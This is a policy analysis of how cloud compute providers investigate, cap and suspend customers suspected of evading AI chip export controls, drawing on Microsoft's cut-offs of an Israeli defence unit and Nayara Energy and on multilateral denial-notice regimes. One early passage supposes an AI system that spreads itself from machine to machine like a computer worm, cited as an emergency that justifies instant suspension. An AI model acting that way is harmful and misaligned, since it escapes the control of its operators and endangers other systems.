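The customer in the earlier example forecast that it would use 100 chips and now uses 5,000, so the provider should ask it why. If the customer produces a new contract to train a model for a European bank, the provider can check the contract and close the enquiry. If the customer doesn't reply within five days, the provider can limit it to the 100 chips it forecast. If the provider then finds that a company on the Entity List is paying the customer's bills, and a company register shows that the same company owns the customer, the provider has two independent reasons to suspend service.

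The provider can notify the authorities at any stage, but doing so can conflict with questioning the customer. A guilty customer that is questioned learns that it is under suspicion, and may copy its data or destroy records. The law could let investigators ask a provider to delay its questions for a fixed period, such as seven days. It would also have to protect the provider from liability for supplying computing during that time.

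In some emergencies, a provider has no time to question the customer before suspending an account. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, spreading itself from machine to machine. If network records show the attack, the engineer on duty should be able to suspend the account, and a senior manager should review the decision within a day. Heim and colleagues also compare compute providers to airlines, which have to refuse boarding to certain passengers. However, airlines do this before take-off, while a provider may have to cut off a customer whose work is half finished.

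### Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry

Two Microsoft decisions from 2025 show how a provider handles a cut-off. They concerned storage, AI services and office software, so they are better evidence about investigations and appeals than about stopping a training run.

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, with help from an outside firm. On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms prohibit such use. On 15 August, the company opened a formal review, to be conducted by the law firm Covington & Burling.

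Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. This was 50 days after the newspaper's report and 41 days after the review began. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, explains that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files, to protect the customer's privacy. The records supported "elements" of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

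Microsoft acted on that partial confirmation and still does not know what the files contained. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) criticises the completed review for leaving this question unanswered. Providers that promise not to read their customers' data will often be in the same position, so a rule requiring proof of what the data contained would seldom let them suspend access.

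Microsoft's own records had not been enough to start the process. The first review found no breach, and Smith thanked *The Guardian* because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. In the second review, Microsoft had specific claims to check, such as the use of storage for recorded calls. Providers therefore need a way for employees and outsiders to report what they know, and Microsoft has since opened an anonymous channel for its staff. Providers should also not rely solely on staff whose business depends on a customer to judge that customer. According to an Israeli newspaper report summarised by The Decoder, Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli office had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems.

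Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the ministry's representatives could submit information showing that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms. It calls the decision a suspension but gives no end date and mentions no appeal to anyone outside Microsoft.

The recordings may already have left Microsoft's servers by the time the company acted. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* cites unnamed sources who said that the unit had stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of data in the Netherlands. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the newspaper's report, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to requests for comment. If this account is right, the unit kept its data because it had moved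 it about six weeks before Microsoft cut off its services.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is majority-owned by Russian companies, including Rosneft. Microsoft stopped serving Nayara on 22 July, according to people who spoke to Business Recorder. Nayara's employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. The company complained that it could not reach its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full.

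The European Union had published its sanctions on Nayara, so Microsoft could learn of them without an investigation. The dispute was about which law applied. In a statement quoted by Oladimeji (2025), Nayara said that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to act, and that Microsoft had given it no notice, consultation or recourse. This is only Nayara's account. EU sanctions apply to companies established in the European Union and to business done there, so an American provider may have to follow them for services it supplies through European subsidiaries or staff.

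On 28 July, Nayara announced that it had started legal proceedings. By 30 July, Microsoft had restored its services, just before the Delhi High Court was due to hear the case, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). The outage had lasted about eight days, and Nayara said its data was intact. According to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), the company also said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour. Since Microsoft had already restored service, that outcome does little to show whether the suspension was lawful.

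Microsoft acted much faster against Nayara than against the Israeli unit because it could rely on a public list. But a list only identifies the customer, so the provider still has to establish whether the law behind the list covers the service. A day or two of legal advice before cutting off access could prevent a reversal a week later.

### An alert on day 20

A provider has much less time to respond during a large training run than Microsoft took in the Israeli case. Suppose a customer is training a model on 48,000 H100s and will complete 10^26 operations in 60 days. On day 20, with a third of the work done, the provider learns that a company on the Entity List may own the customer.

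If the provider leaves access unchanged during its review, the customer will have completed (20 + r) ÷ 60 of the run by the cut-off, where r is the length of the review in days. If the provider limits the customer to a fraction c of its chips during the review, the share completed is (20 + c × r) ÷ 60, assuming that the run's speed is proportional to the number of chips.

| Length of review | Day of decision | Completed with no limit | Completed at half capacity | Completed if suspended on day 20 |
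|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 25 | 42% (4.2 × 10^25 operations) | 38% | 33% |
| 15 days | 35 | 58% (5.8 × 10^25 operations) | 46% | 33% |
| 45 days | 65 | 100%, on day 60 | 71% | 33% |

Without restricting the run first, the provider would have to complete its review in less than ten days to stop the run before it is half finished. A 41-day review, as long as Microsoft's, would end on day 61, one day after the customer finished training.

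Suspending the customer on day 20 prevents this, but it is expensive if the customer is innocent. At $5 a chip-hour, 48,000 chips cost $5.76 million a day, so a 15-day suspension would leave about $86 million of computing unused. In the earlier example of a provider that classified 10,000 jobs, three in four alerts were false. At that rate, suspending every flagged customer for 15 days would waste $259 million of innocent customers' computing for each guilty customer prevented from completing another quarter of its run. Capping them all at half capacity instead would halve both the cost and the benefit.

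A faster review is a better way to reduce the damage. Cutting the review from 15 days to five saves an innocent suspended customer about $58 million, enough to hire many investigators. Providers could prepare for faster reviews by collecting ownership records and naming a reviewer before a large run begins.

The table also overstates what the provider achieves, because the customer can continue elsewhere from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the partly trained model and the other numbers needed to resume training. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters is 14 terabytes. The customer could copy it out in about three hours over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The Israeli unit reportedly moved more than 500 times as much data.

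After a cut-off on day 35, the customer would have 25 days' work left on 48,000 chips. How much the cut-off delays it depends on what it can rent next:

| H100s available elsewhere | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|
| 48,000 | 25 days |
| 24,000 | 50 days |
| 5,000 | 8 months |
| 750 | More than 4 years |

A cut-off therefore has a large effect only if other large providers also refuse the customer. If one of them accepts the customer, the cut-off interrupts training only briefly. The unfinished model may also be useful as it is, although the last phase of training usually improves a model noticeably.

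Heim and Egan's claim holds for access to the chips, which the provider can end on day 1 or day 59, but not for what the customer has already made.

### Stored data, model weights and dependent services

When a provider suspends a customer, it has to decide what happens to the customer's files on its servers. Nayara's complaint about losing access to its own data is a good reason to treat some files differently from others. A company needs its payroll records and contracts to operate, and they don't help it train a model. The provider could return these within a day or two and hold checkpoints and weights until it finishes the review.

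A provider that cannot read a customer's files may have trouble telling which ones are checkpoints. It could require customers with large training runs to keep their checkpoints in a separate storage area. It could also limit outgoing traffic as soon as a review starts. At 100 megabits a second, a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take about 13 days to transfer out. The weights alone, at two bytes for each of a trillion parameters, would take about 44 hours. A text chatbot could keep answering many of its users under this limit because its replies are small.

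Neither measure helps if the customer has been copying every checkpoint to another company's servers since the first day. The contract could forbid customers from storing copies of a large run's checkpoints elsewhere without the provider's agreement, but honest developers want such copies in case a data centre burns down or a provider cuts them off by mistake. As a fair compromise, an independent company could hold the backup and release it when the review clears the customer.

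After termination, the provider should return the weights by a fixed date unless a law may bar the customer from having them. If it is unclear whether such a law applies, the provider can keep a sealed copy until a court or regulator decides. Deleting the files would destroy evidence and make a mistaken decision impossible to correct.

Other people may depend on what the customer runs. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that the refiner Nayara had to find a temporary substitute for its email when Microsoft suspended its services. Nayara was also reducing its refinery's output at the time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The cut in output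 therefore doesn't show how a cloud suspension affects a refinery.

A cap can protect dependent services better than a full suspension. If a customer trains a model on 4,600 chips and uses another 400 to run a finished model for hospitals, the provider can stop the training and leave the 400 connected. The provider needs to know beforehand which machines serve the hospitals to do this quickly. Customers should list any service whose loss could endanger people, and the provider should check the list before an emergency, because a customer under suspicion has a reason to call everything essential.

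If one of a reseller's 200 customers is under suspicion, suspending the reseller's account would also disconnect the other 199. The provider's contract should require the reseller to suspend a named customer within an hour, and allow the provider to suspend the whole account only if the reseller fails to do so.

### Contract terms and legal protection

Without suitable terms, a provider that restricts a customer may be breaking its own contract. The main terms it needs are:

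- a duty on the customer to answer questions about its owners, its payers and its use of the chips by a set deadline
- a right to cap or suspend service on listed grounds, including good-faith compliance with a published government rule
- a list of the countries whose sanctions and export laws can lead to a restriction
- rules for keeping, returning and deleting data, with separate treatment of checkpoints and weights
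- a formula for fees and compensation during a suspension
- a way to appeal, with deadlines for both sides

The second term matters for the remote-access rule because the rule's legal basis is disputed. If a data centre in Japan cuts a customer from 800 H100s to 757 to comply with § 744.24 and a court later strikes the section down, the customer might sue over the 43 it lost. A clause covering good-faith compliance would still give the data centre a defence. The third term would have reduced the uncertainty in a dispute like Nayara's, where the provider, the customer and the sanctions came from three jurisdictions.

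If the customer has to pay during a suspension, the provider loses nothing by acting on weak evidence, but a provider that has to refund $5.76 million a day has a strong reason to ignore all but the clearest breaches. One solution is to charge the customer nothing while it cannot use the chips and, if the review clears it, to extend its contract by the same number of days at the old price. If a government ordered the suspension and the customer turns out to be innocent, the government could compensate both companies.

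The contract cannot protect a provider from penalties for acting too slowly. Strong evidence received on day 20 could count as knowledge under the EAR and make it unlawful to keep supplying the customer during a 15-day review. The 90-day period in the remote-access rule covers only services that began before the rule was published, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so it does not solve this problem. A rental rule that allows a fixed time for an enquiry should therefore also protect the provider from liability during that time.

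The law could also limit a provider's liability to the customer if the provider follows the required procedure and acts in good faith. US banks have legal protection when they report a suspicious customer. Losing access usually harms a customer more directly than a confidential report does, so the protection for compute providers should be narrower. It should not cover a provider that skips a required review, invents a reason, or suspends a customer to make chips available to somebody who pays more.

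### Wrongful cut-offs, political pressure and trust

A provider's first obligation to most customers is to keep the machines running, and any right to suspend a customer makes the service less reliable. If a provider mistakenly suspends a developer in the middle of a $350 million training run, the developer could lose months to a competitor. Power cuts do similar damage, but a developer can prepare for them with backup generators and spare machines, whereas it has no comparable protection against a provider that misreads its ownership records.

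Political pressure may also lead a provider to treat customers unequally, even when it has the facts right. Employees and investors had been pressing Microsoft over its work for the Israeli military before it disabled the unit's services, according to the Irish Examiner. Microsoft also had evidence, so the pressure does not make its decision wrong. But another customer could have broken the same term without attracting protests or a newspaper investigation. Governments can apply pressure too, for example by hinting that a provider will lose public contracts unless it drops a company they dislike.

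Smith defended the decision by pointing out that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. This is a good argument when the customer can easily go elsewhere. It is weaker when only a few companies can supply 48,000 chips, because their decisions then largely determine who can train a large model. Lawfare argues that government customers also depend so heavily on technology companies that these companies now have "kill switches" over some surveillance programmes, and that this power brings new responsibilities.

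Foreign customers have the most reason to worry, since they may lose service because of a law their own country didn't pass. Nayara called Microsoft's action a "dangerous precedent for corporate overreach", as quoted by S&P Global (2025). Such cases may encourage customers to move to foreign rivals, but these two provide limited evidence of that. Nayara switched to an Indian email service because it had lost its old one. Israel's defence establishment has moved some of its cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to a report cited in JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*. Both companies are American, so the defence establishment lost some trust in Microsoft without abandoning American providers. The ministry was also expected to renew some of its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale.

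Notice is the simplest safeguard. The provider should tell the customer what it is restricting, which contract term or law it relies on and how to appeal, and should share any evidence it can disclose. If it caps usage because the customer has changed owners, it can usually give notice in advance. If it suspects that the customer would respond to a warning by copying a model and leaving, it should restrict access first and send the notice within the hour.

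An appeal must be decided quickly to be useful. The customer could have three days to submit evidence, and a reviewer who took no part in the original decision could have two more to rule. The restriction should stay in place during those five days, because otherwise a guilty customer could finish its run while appealing. For an innocent customer with 48,000 chips, a five-day suspension would leave about $29 million of computing unused, which is another reason to prefer a cap to a suspension when the evidence is weak.

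A customer that loses the appeal should be able to ask for an independent review. Microsoft used an outside law firm, but chose the firm itself. A stronger arrangement would let both sides choose a reviewer from a list agreed when they sign the contract, and give the reviewer power to order the provider to restore service. A legal ban would still bind the reviewer, who could decide only whether it applied to this customer. To guard against political pressure, the reviewer could ask for any government request in writing and compare the provider's treatment of this customer with its treatment of others.

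The reviewer could also settle questions that the provider cannot answer without reading the customer's private files. A customer accused of training a military model could open its code and data to the reviewer, who would report only whether the accusation was true. The customer should be free to refuse, since its files may contain trade secrets or other people's personal information. If it refused, the reviewer would have to decide from billing records, ownership documents and any other evidence the provider had.

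## Coordinating customer checks between countries

A customer that loses its appeal in one country can take its checkpoint to a provider in another. Governments that license exports have long had a similar problem, because a buyer that cannot get a machine tool from Germany can ask a Swiss company. They deal with it through multilateral export-control regimes, groups of supplier countries that agree on what to control and tell one another which exports they have refused to license.

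### How the regimes treat a refused licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear equipment and related dual-use items, and the Australia Group covers items useful for chemical and biological weapons. Members of each group put its common control list into national law and make their own licensing decisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2026) that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licence applications.

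The regimes differ in what a member must do before it licenses a sale that another member has refused. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) let a member approve the sale first and notify the others afterwards. For items on two lists of sensitive goods, a member reports each refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. It reports other refusals in bulk twice a year. If another member approves an essentially identical sale of a sensitive item within three years of the refusal, it must report the approval within the same time limits, so the goods may arrive before the other members are told.

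Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a member must consult any other member that has refused an essentially identical export before it grants a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar rule for dual-use items in 1992. These commitments are often called "no undercut" policies, but neither allows the member that refused the earlier export to veto the new licence.

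| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group, dual-use items | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving what another member refused | Allowed, with notice afterwards for sensitive items | Only after consultation | Only after consultation |
| How long the refusal counts | Three years | No period in the published guidelines | Until it expires or the first member rescinds it |
| Who decides in the end | The member approving the sale | The member approving the sale | The member approving the sale |

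The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) comes closer to what a cloud service needs. Member states notify one another when they refuse, suspend, limit or revoke a licence. After a suspension, the state must send the others its final assessment. A state asked to approve a transaction essentially identical to one already refused must first consult the state that refused it, which has ten working days to say whether it considers the two the same.

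None of these systems would currently identify many cloud customers. BIS created the control-list entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, without agreement in Wassenaar, so a US refusal under that entry need not lead to a Wassenaar notice. The five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion were not among Wassenaar's 41 participants in January 2015. Russia was a participant, and Wassenaar decides everything by consensus, so it is an unpromising place to negotiate controls on cloud services.

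### A notice about a customer

A refused licence is a single dated decision, whereas a cloud customer's access can change repeatedly. A customer might pass its checks in January, reach a cap in March, lose access on 2 April and regain it on 9 April. A notice of the lost access sent on 2 April would be out of date a week later, and a provider in another country that relied on it would turn away a customer that the first provider was serving again.

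The notice therefore has to describe a current status, and the issuing country has to update it after each change. Most of the fields can come from Wassenaar's list for sensitive items:

| Wassenaar notice | Cloud notice |
|---|---|
| Refusing country | Issuing country, with a reference number that stays the same through every update |
| Item number and description | Chip type, and whether a fast network linked the machines |
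| Number of units | Aggregate TPP and chip-hours used |
| Buyer and end user, with addresses | Registration numbers of the customer and its ultimate parent |
| Intermediaries and agents | Resellers and payers |
| Stated end use | Declared work and forecast use |
| Reason for the denial | The law or contract term, and the kind of evidence |
| No equivalent | Status (refused, capped, suspended, terminated or reinstated), expiry date and any appeal |

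Wassenaar's deadlines would be too slow here. In the earlier example, a customer that lost access on day 35 of a 60-day training run needed another 25 days on 48,000 H100s to finish. A notice sent 30 days after the cut-off would reach other countries five days after the customer had completed the run elsewhere. Notice of a suspension or termination should go out within 24 hours.

That speed is practical only if notices are rare. Countries could limit them to customers that use or request more than about 8 million TPP, the level suggested earlier for full ownership checks, and to a short list of grounds such as false identity, a prohibited owner, concealed splitting of use or an attack on other systems. Late payment would not qualify. The provider would report the case to its government, which would check that it met the criteria before sending the notice. If providers sent notices themselves,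 one might blacklist a customer for moving to a competitor.

A suspension notice should lapse after 15 days, when the suspension also lapses unless the provider renews it. A notice of a cap can end when the customer gives a good explanation or obtains a licence. A three-year limit for termination notices would match the period in Wassenaar, but that is a long time for a start-up whose dishonest founder has left, so it should be able to ask for an early review.

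### Repeated notices and mistakes

Several denial notices about one customer may look like strong evidence against it, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group gives weight to such repetition. Under its guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), suppliers should show restraint in sensitive exports, especially to a state with entities on its territory that more than one member government has named in active denial notices.

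Counting notices from other countries works if the governments reached their decisions separately. But suppose a Dutch provider terminates a customer, and providers in Japan and South Korea then refuse that customer because of the Dutch notice. All three countries' notices now rest on the same evidence, so if the Dutch provider misread a company register, all three are wrong. Each notice should state whether the issuing country has its own evidence, and other countries should count only the notices backed by such evidence.

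A mistake in a shared notice also does more damage than one provider's mistake. An innocent customer suspended by one company can look for another supplier, but after a shared notice, every large provider may refuse to serve it. The issuing country should send a correction to everyone who received the original. Each recipient should then lift, within a day, any restriction that rested only on that notice, and confirm that it has done so. EU law already imposes part of this duty for personal data. Under Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that corrects a record must normally tell everyone to whom it gave the old one.

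A customer who can see the notice is often the first to spot an error in it. The Wassenaar Arrangement treats the information its members exchange as privileged diplomatic communications. This secrecy is tolerable for a refused export because the applicant at least knows about the refusal, but a cloud customer could apply to five providers without learning why they all refused. The customer should receive a copy of the notice, with any secret evidence removed, unless investigators have asked for a short, fixed delay.

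### A duty not to re-host

Once notices are in place, countries could also forbid their providers to take on a customer that a provider in another country has terminated, at least until the two governments have talked. The rule would need to define what counts as the same customer and the same service.

The Australia Group treats equipment sales as essentially identical if the specifications are the same or similar and the consignee is the same. A cloud customer could quickly get around the second condition by opening an account in the name of another subsidiary, so the duty should apply to all companies under the same ultimate parent. It could be limited to AI computing above 8 million TPP, counted across the whole corporate group, because covering every kind of account would be far too broad. For example, if the Singapore subsidiary of a large bank lied about a training run, the bank's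 Madrid branch should not lose its payroll system.

The Australia Group also exempts refusals under "catch-all" controls, which apply to unlisted goods when the government suspects a weapons use. Cloud providers almost always terminate a customer because of who the customer is or what it is doing, since the chips are the same for everyone. These reasons are much like the suspicions behind a catch-all refusal, so copying the exemption would remove most terminations from the duty. The countries would have to agree on a list of grounds instead.

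The provider needs to know what it may supply during a consultation. If the customer in the training example received 48,000 chips during a consultation of ten working days, it would finish more than half of its remaining work. The provider could instead offer up to 750 H100s. The remaining work would take years on those chips, but an innocent customer could at least keep its existing services running.

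The duty must also cover cases where the first country does not reply. If the second country had to refuse the customer until it received a reply, any government could block a sale by not replying. The EU regulation instead lets the consulting state assume, after ten working days without a reply, that the consulted state does not consider the transactions identical. For a cloud customer, a reply within five working days seems feasible, because the first country has just dealt with the case. If no reply came by then, the second country would decide for itself and record its reasons.

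There should be an exception for services whose loss could endanger people. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) similarly allow suppliers, in exceptional cases, to equip a state that lacks full international safeguards if the transfer is essential to the safe operation of an existing facility. Whether suppliers intend to authorise or deny the transfer, they should inform the other members and, if appropriate, consult them. A provider that takes over a terminated customer's hospital service could send a similar notice, giving the number of chips and their purpose.

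Some terminated customers will already have an account with a second provider, and private set intersection could reveal these accounts. If the second provider closed such an account automatically, the customer would be punished twice on the same evidence. The second provider should instead freeze any increase in service and review the account against its own records.

### Remote computing under other countries' export laws

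A government can act on a notice only if its own law allows it. US law now applies to some foreign data centres because of the chips they contain. Most other export laws cover information and software that cross a border, and a customer that runs its own program on rented chips receives neither.

The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021) sets out how British export controls apply to the cloud. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use controlled goods, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals. If somebody in the United Kingdom lets a person abroad open a controlled blueprint, that is a transfer and needs a licence. The rule depends on where the exporter and the intended recipient are, not on where the server is. A company in Shenzhen that trains its own model on rented chips in London obtains no blueprint, so an ordinary rental appears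 to fall outside this control. That could change if the provider also gave technical help for weapons of mass destruction, because the United Kingdom requires a licence for such help.

The British guidance also makes the owner of the technology responsible for compliance, not the company that runs the server, which is nearly the reverse of the US rule on data centres. When a licence expires, the owner must make sure that nobody abroad can still open the controlled files. British export law therefore already requires remote access to end on a set date, although it protects documents and not computing power.

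The British test also sorts customers differently from the American one, because it depends on the recipient's location and not on nationality. It treats an engineer in London as a domestic recipient, even if the engineer works for a Chinese-owned company, and a British engineer who opens the same file in Dubai as an overseas one. Under the US remote-access rule, the result would depend mainly on where the parent company is headquartered.

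The EU regulation defines an export to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union. According to Global Sanctions, a private guide, running software for a customer in the cloud is generally not an export as long as no executable program is transferred. The European Commission (2021) has issued non-binding guidance on the regulation for research organisations, but companies still find the position unclear. In AmCham EU's *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025), American companies operating in Europe asked the Commission to explain what counts as an export when software or technology is in the cloud, and who the exporter is, as they had first done in October 2021. The EU can also ban a computing service directly, outside export law, as it did for Russia.

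Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to provide listed technology, including programs, to a foreign country or a non-resident. Under the economy ministry's guidance, a company that only stores its own files on a foreign server is generally not providing technology. Since May 2022 the ministry has also required permission to give such technology to some individuals living in Japan who are under the strong influence of a foreign government or company. This requirement resembles the American interest in who controls a customer, but it covers people who receive technology, not companies that rent chips.

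Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers transmitting controlled technology electronically and making it available to somebody abroad. Here too, the control applies to the technology. In February 2025 a Singapore minister, Tan See Leng, told Parliament that the country enforces multilaterally agreed export controls but is not legally obliged to enforce another country's unilateral ones. A notice based only on § 744.24 would therefore have little official force in Singapore, though a local operator might obey it to keep its supply of American chips.

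### Compute providers in proposed AI agreements

An international agreement could give all of these governments the same legal basis for customer checks. The only general treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, requires its parties to assess and reduce the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has no provision on identifying a data centre's customers.

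In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues suggest that an international body certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license and monitor its own developers, and the body would check whether the country's rules met a common standard. Members would restrict trade with countries that failed, both in AI products and in inputs such as chips. Customer identification and reporting would follow national law, so providers in Japan and the Netherlands could still ask their customers different questions.

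*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies much less on trust in national regulators. Its draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to monitoring under the agreement. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations at the 40 per cent rate used earlier, so the rule would miss few clusters large enough to matter. Inspectors would monitor the chips and what they run, and would depend less on knowing the customer. This would intrude on a great many ordinary businesses, because 16 H100s have a TPP of about 253,000, one forty-seventh of the threshold in the US remote-access rule. The draft also assumes that the United States and China will lead the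 arrangement together.

A more modest agreement could leave inspection to national authorities and standardise only what they need to understand one another. Providers would record the ultimate parent of every customer above 8 million TPP, keep hourly totals of chips in use, and report within a day any termination on one of the agreed grounds. Countries with very different views on AI risk could accept these rules, and without them one country would find it hard to check a notice from another.

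### Will customers simply move?

The usual objection to such a scheme is that customers will go to providers who ask fewer questions. Some evidence suggests that controls on computing do shift demand. The National Law Review's article on the "new toaster" links the rise in South-East Asian chip imports mentioned earlier to falling demand in China after the US restrictions, but it gives no figures for the shift.

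But the Chinese customers moved to data centres full of American chips, so BIS could cover them with another rule. To escape US export law altogether, they would need other hardware, which is scarcer. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls were working, and Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Even 200,000 chips, at roughly 12,000 TPP each, equal about 150,000 H100s on paper, or three clusters of the size in the training example. In practice, they might do less work because of their software and networks.

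The remote-access rule also makes it harder for new chip designers to supply alternative chips. Holland & Knight explain that chip factories and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is on an approved list or counts as "authorised". Designers with headquarters in Israel, a friendly country, cannot qualify as authorised, so those not on the approved list face immediate disruption.

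Market shares give some support to the same conclusion. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 63 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, but most cloud computing has nothing to do with training AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues, covers AI computing specifically. In its dataset, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, though the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

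The size of the largest cluster outside the agreement is a better measure of the agreement's effect than the members' combined share, because the customer in the training example needs only one willing provider with enough chips. An agreement among the ten or so countries that host the largest clusters could slow such a customer a great deal, even if a hundred other countries stayed out, but it would hardly affect a customer who needs only 500 chips.

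Better coordination does not solve the other problem Heim and Egan warned of, which is losing sight of customers who leave. This is a reason to keep the common duties light for customers who pass their checks, so that honest companies don't want to leave and companies that do leave attract attention.

### Data protection and competition law

A cloud notice mostly concerns companies, but it also includes directors and beneficial owners, whom European data-protection law protects as individuals. Accusing one of them of lying about an owner may amount to accusing them of a crime. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to process data on criminal offences only under official control or where the law specifically permits it. A provider in Frankfurt therefore could not safely keep its own list of suspected fraudsters and email it to Tokyo.

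Under Article 48, a foreign court or agency's demand for personal data does not by itself justify sending it out of the Union. An international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, can provide a basis for the transfer, which is a good reason to put the notice system into one. Until then, countries can reduce the problem by leaving individuals' names out of the notices. The registration numbers of a company and its parent are enough to recognise the customer, and the issuing country can withhold the owners' names until another government makes a formal request.

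Competition law poses a greater risk to the providers themselves. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed among themselves not to serve a customer, an American or European regulator could treat the agreement as a collective boycott, and good intentions would be a weak defence. A company is in a much stronger position if the law compels it to act than if its government has merely encouraged it to join a voluntary scheme. The duty not to re-host should therefore come from legislation, and each provider should deal only with its own government.

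The notice should also omit prices and the remaining contract term, since a competitor could use them to win business from the first provider. Chip-hours are harder to handle, because they show the scale of the risk but also reveal a developer's growth. The second provider would usually need only a range, such as "between 1 and 5 million", while its government could see the exact figure.

### One customer, four countries

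Suppose a Japanese provider runs a data centre in Malaysia, and a Singapore company that belongs to a group in Shenzhen rents 2,000 H100s there. An employee reports that the customer has lied about who is paying and is hiding a military project. Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and China each have some claim to deal with the case, and each can do something the others cannot.

| State | What it can do | Where it is weak |
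|---|---|---|
| Malaysia (chips) | Enter the building and have the machines disconnected | Depends on Japan for company-wide records, and may not want to lose the investment |
| Japan (provider) | Give orders to the company's management and see its totals at all sites | Cannot send inspectors to Malaysia without permission |
| Singapore (customer) | Check the company register and question the directors | Has no control over the chips |
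| China (parent) | Confirm who owns the group | May support the group, or warn it |

The United States would have a fifth claim, because the chips remain subject to its export rules wherever they are.

The country where the chips are should normally decide on caps and suspensions, because it can enforce an order even if the provider resists, without claiming authority outside its territory. This would depart from the British approach to technology, which disregards the server's location. But location matters more for a cluster, which runs in one place, than for a blueprint, which is just as useful wherever someone stores it. Singapore should confirm the customer's ownership within two working days, and Japan should add up what the group uses at the provider's other sites. China would receive the notice after the restriction took effect, since an earlier warning could give the customer time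 to copy its model.

This arrangement fails if the host country does nothing, and a host may hesitate for financial reasons. Malaysia earns money from data centres, and a smaller country might depend on one operator for much of its foreign investment. If the host has not acted within 24 hours of a notice, the provider's home state should be able to order a temporary cap. The home state should also lead from the start when a customer uses linked data centres in several countries, because no single host sees the whole job.

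The provider may then receive contradictory orders, such as a Japanese order to cap the customer's computing use and a Malaysian court order to restore it. The two governments could agree in advance that the stricter order applies for five days while they consult, after which the host country's decision stands. Both legislatures would first have to write this agreement into law, because otherwise it would not bind their courts.

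No agreement among the other three would protect the provider in China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory, and lets Chinese companies sue those that do. A Japanese provider with offices or customers in Shanghai could lose such a case for doing what Malaysia and Japan required. A false declaration or a hidden payer breaches almost any contract, so the provider would be in a better position if it acted on one of these than if it gave the customer's nationality as the reason.
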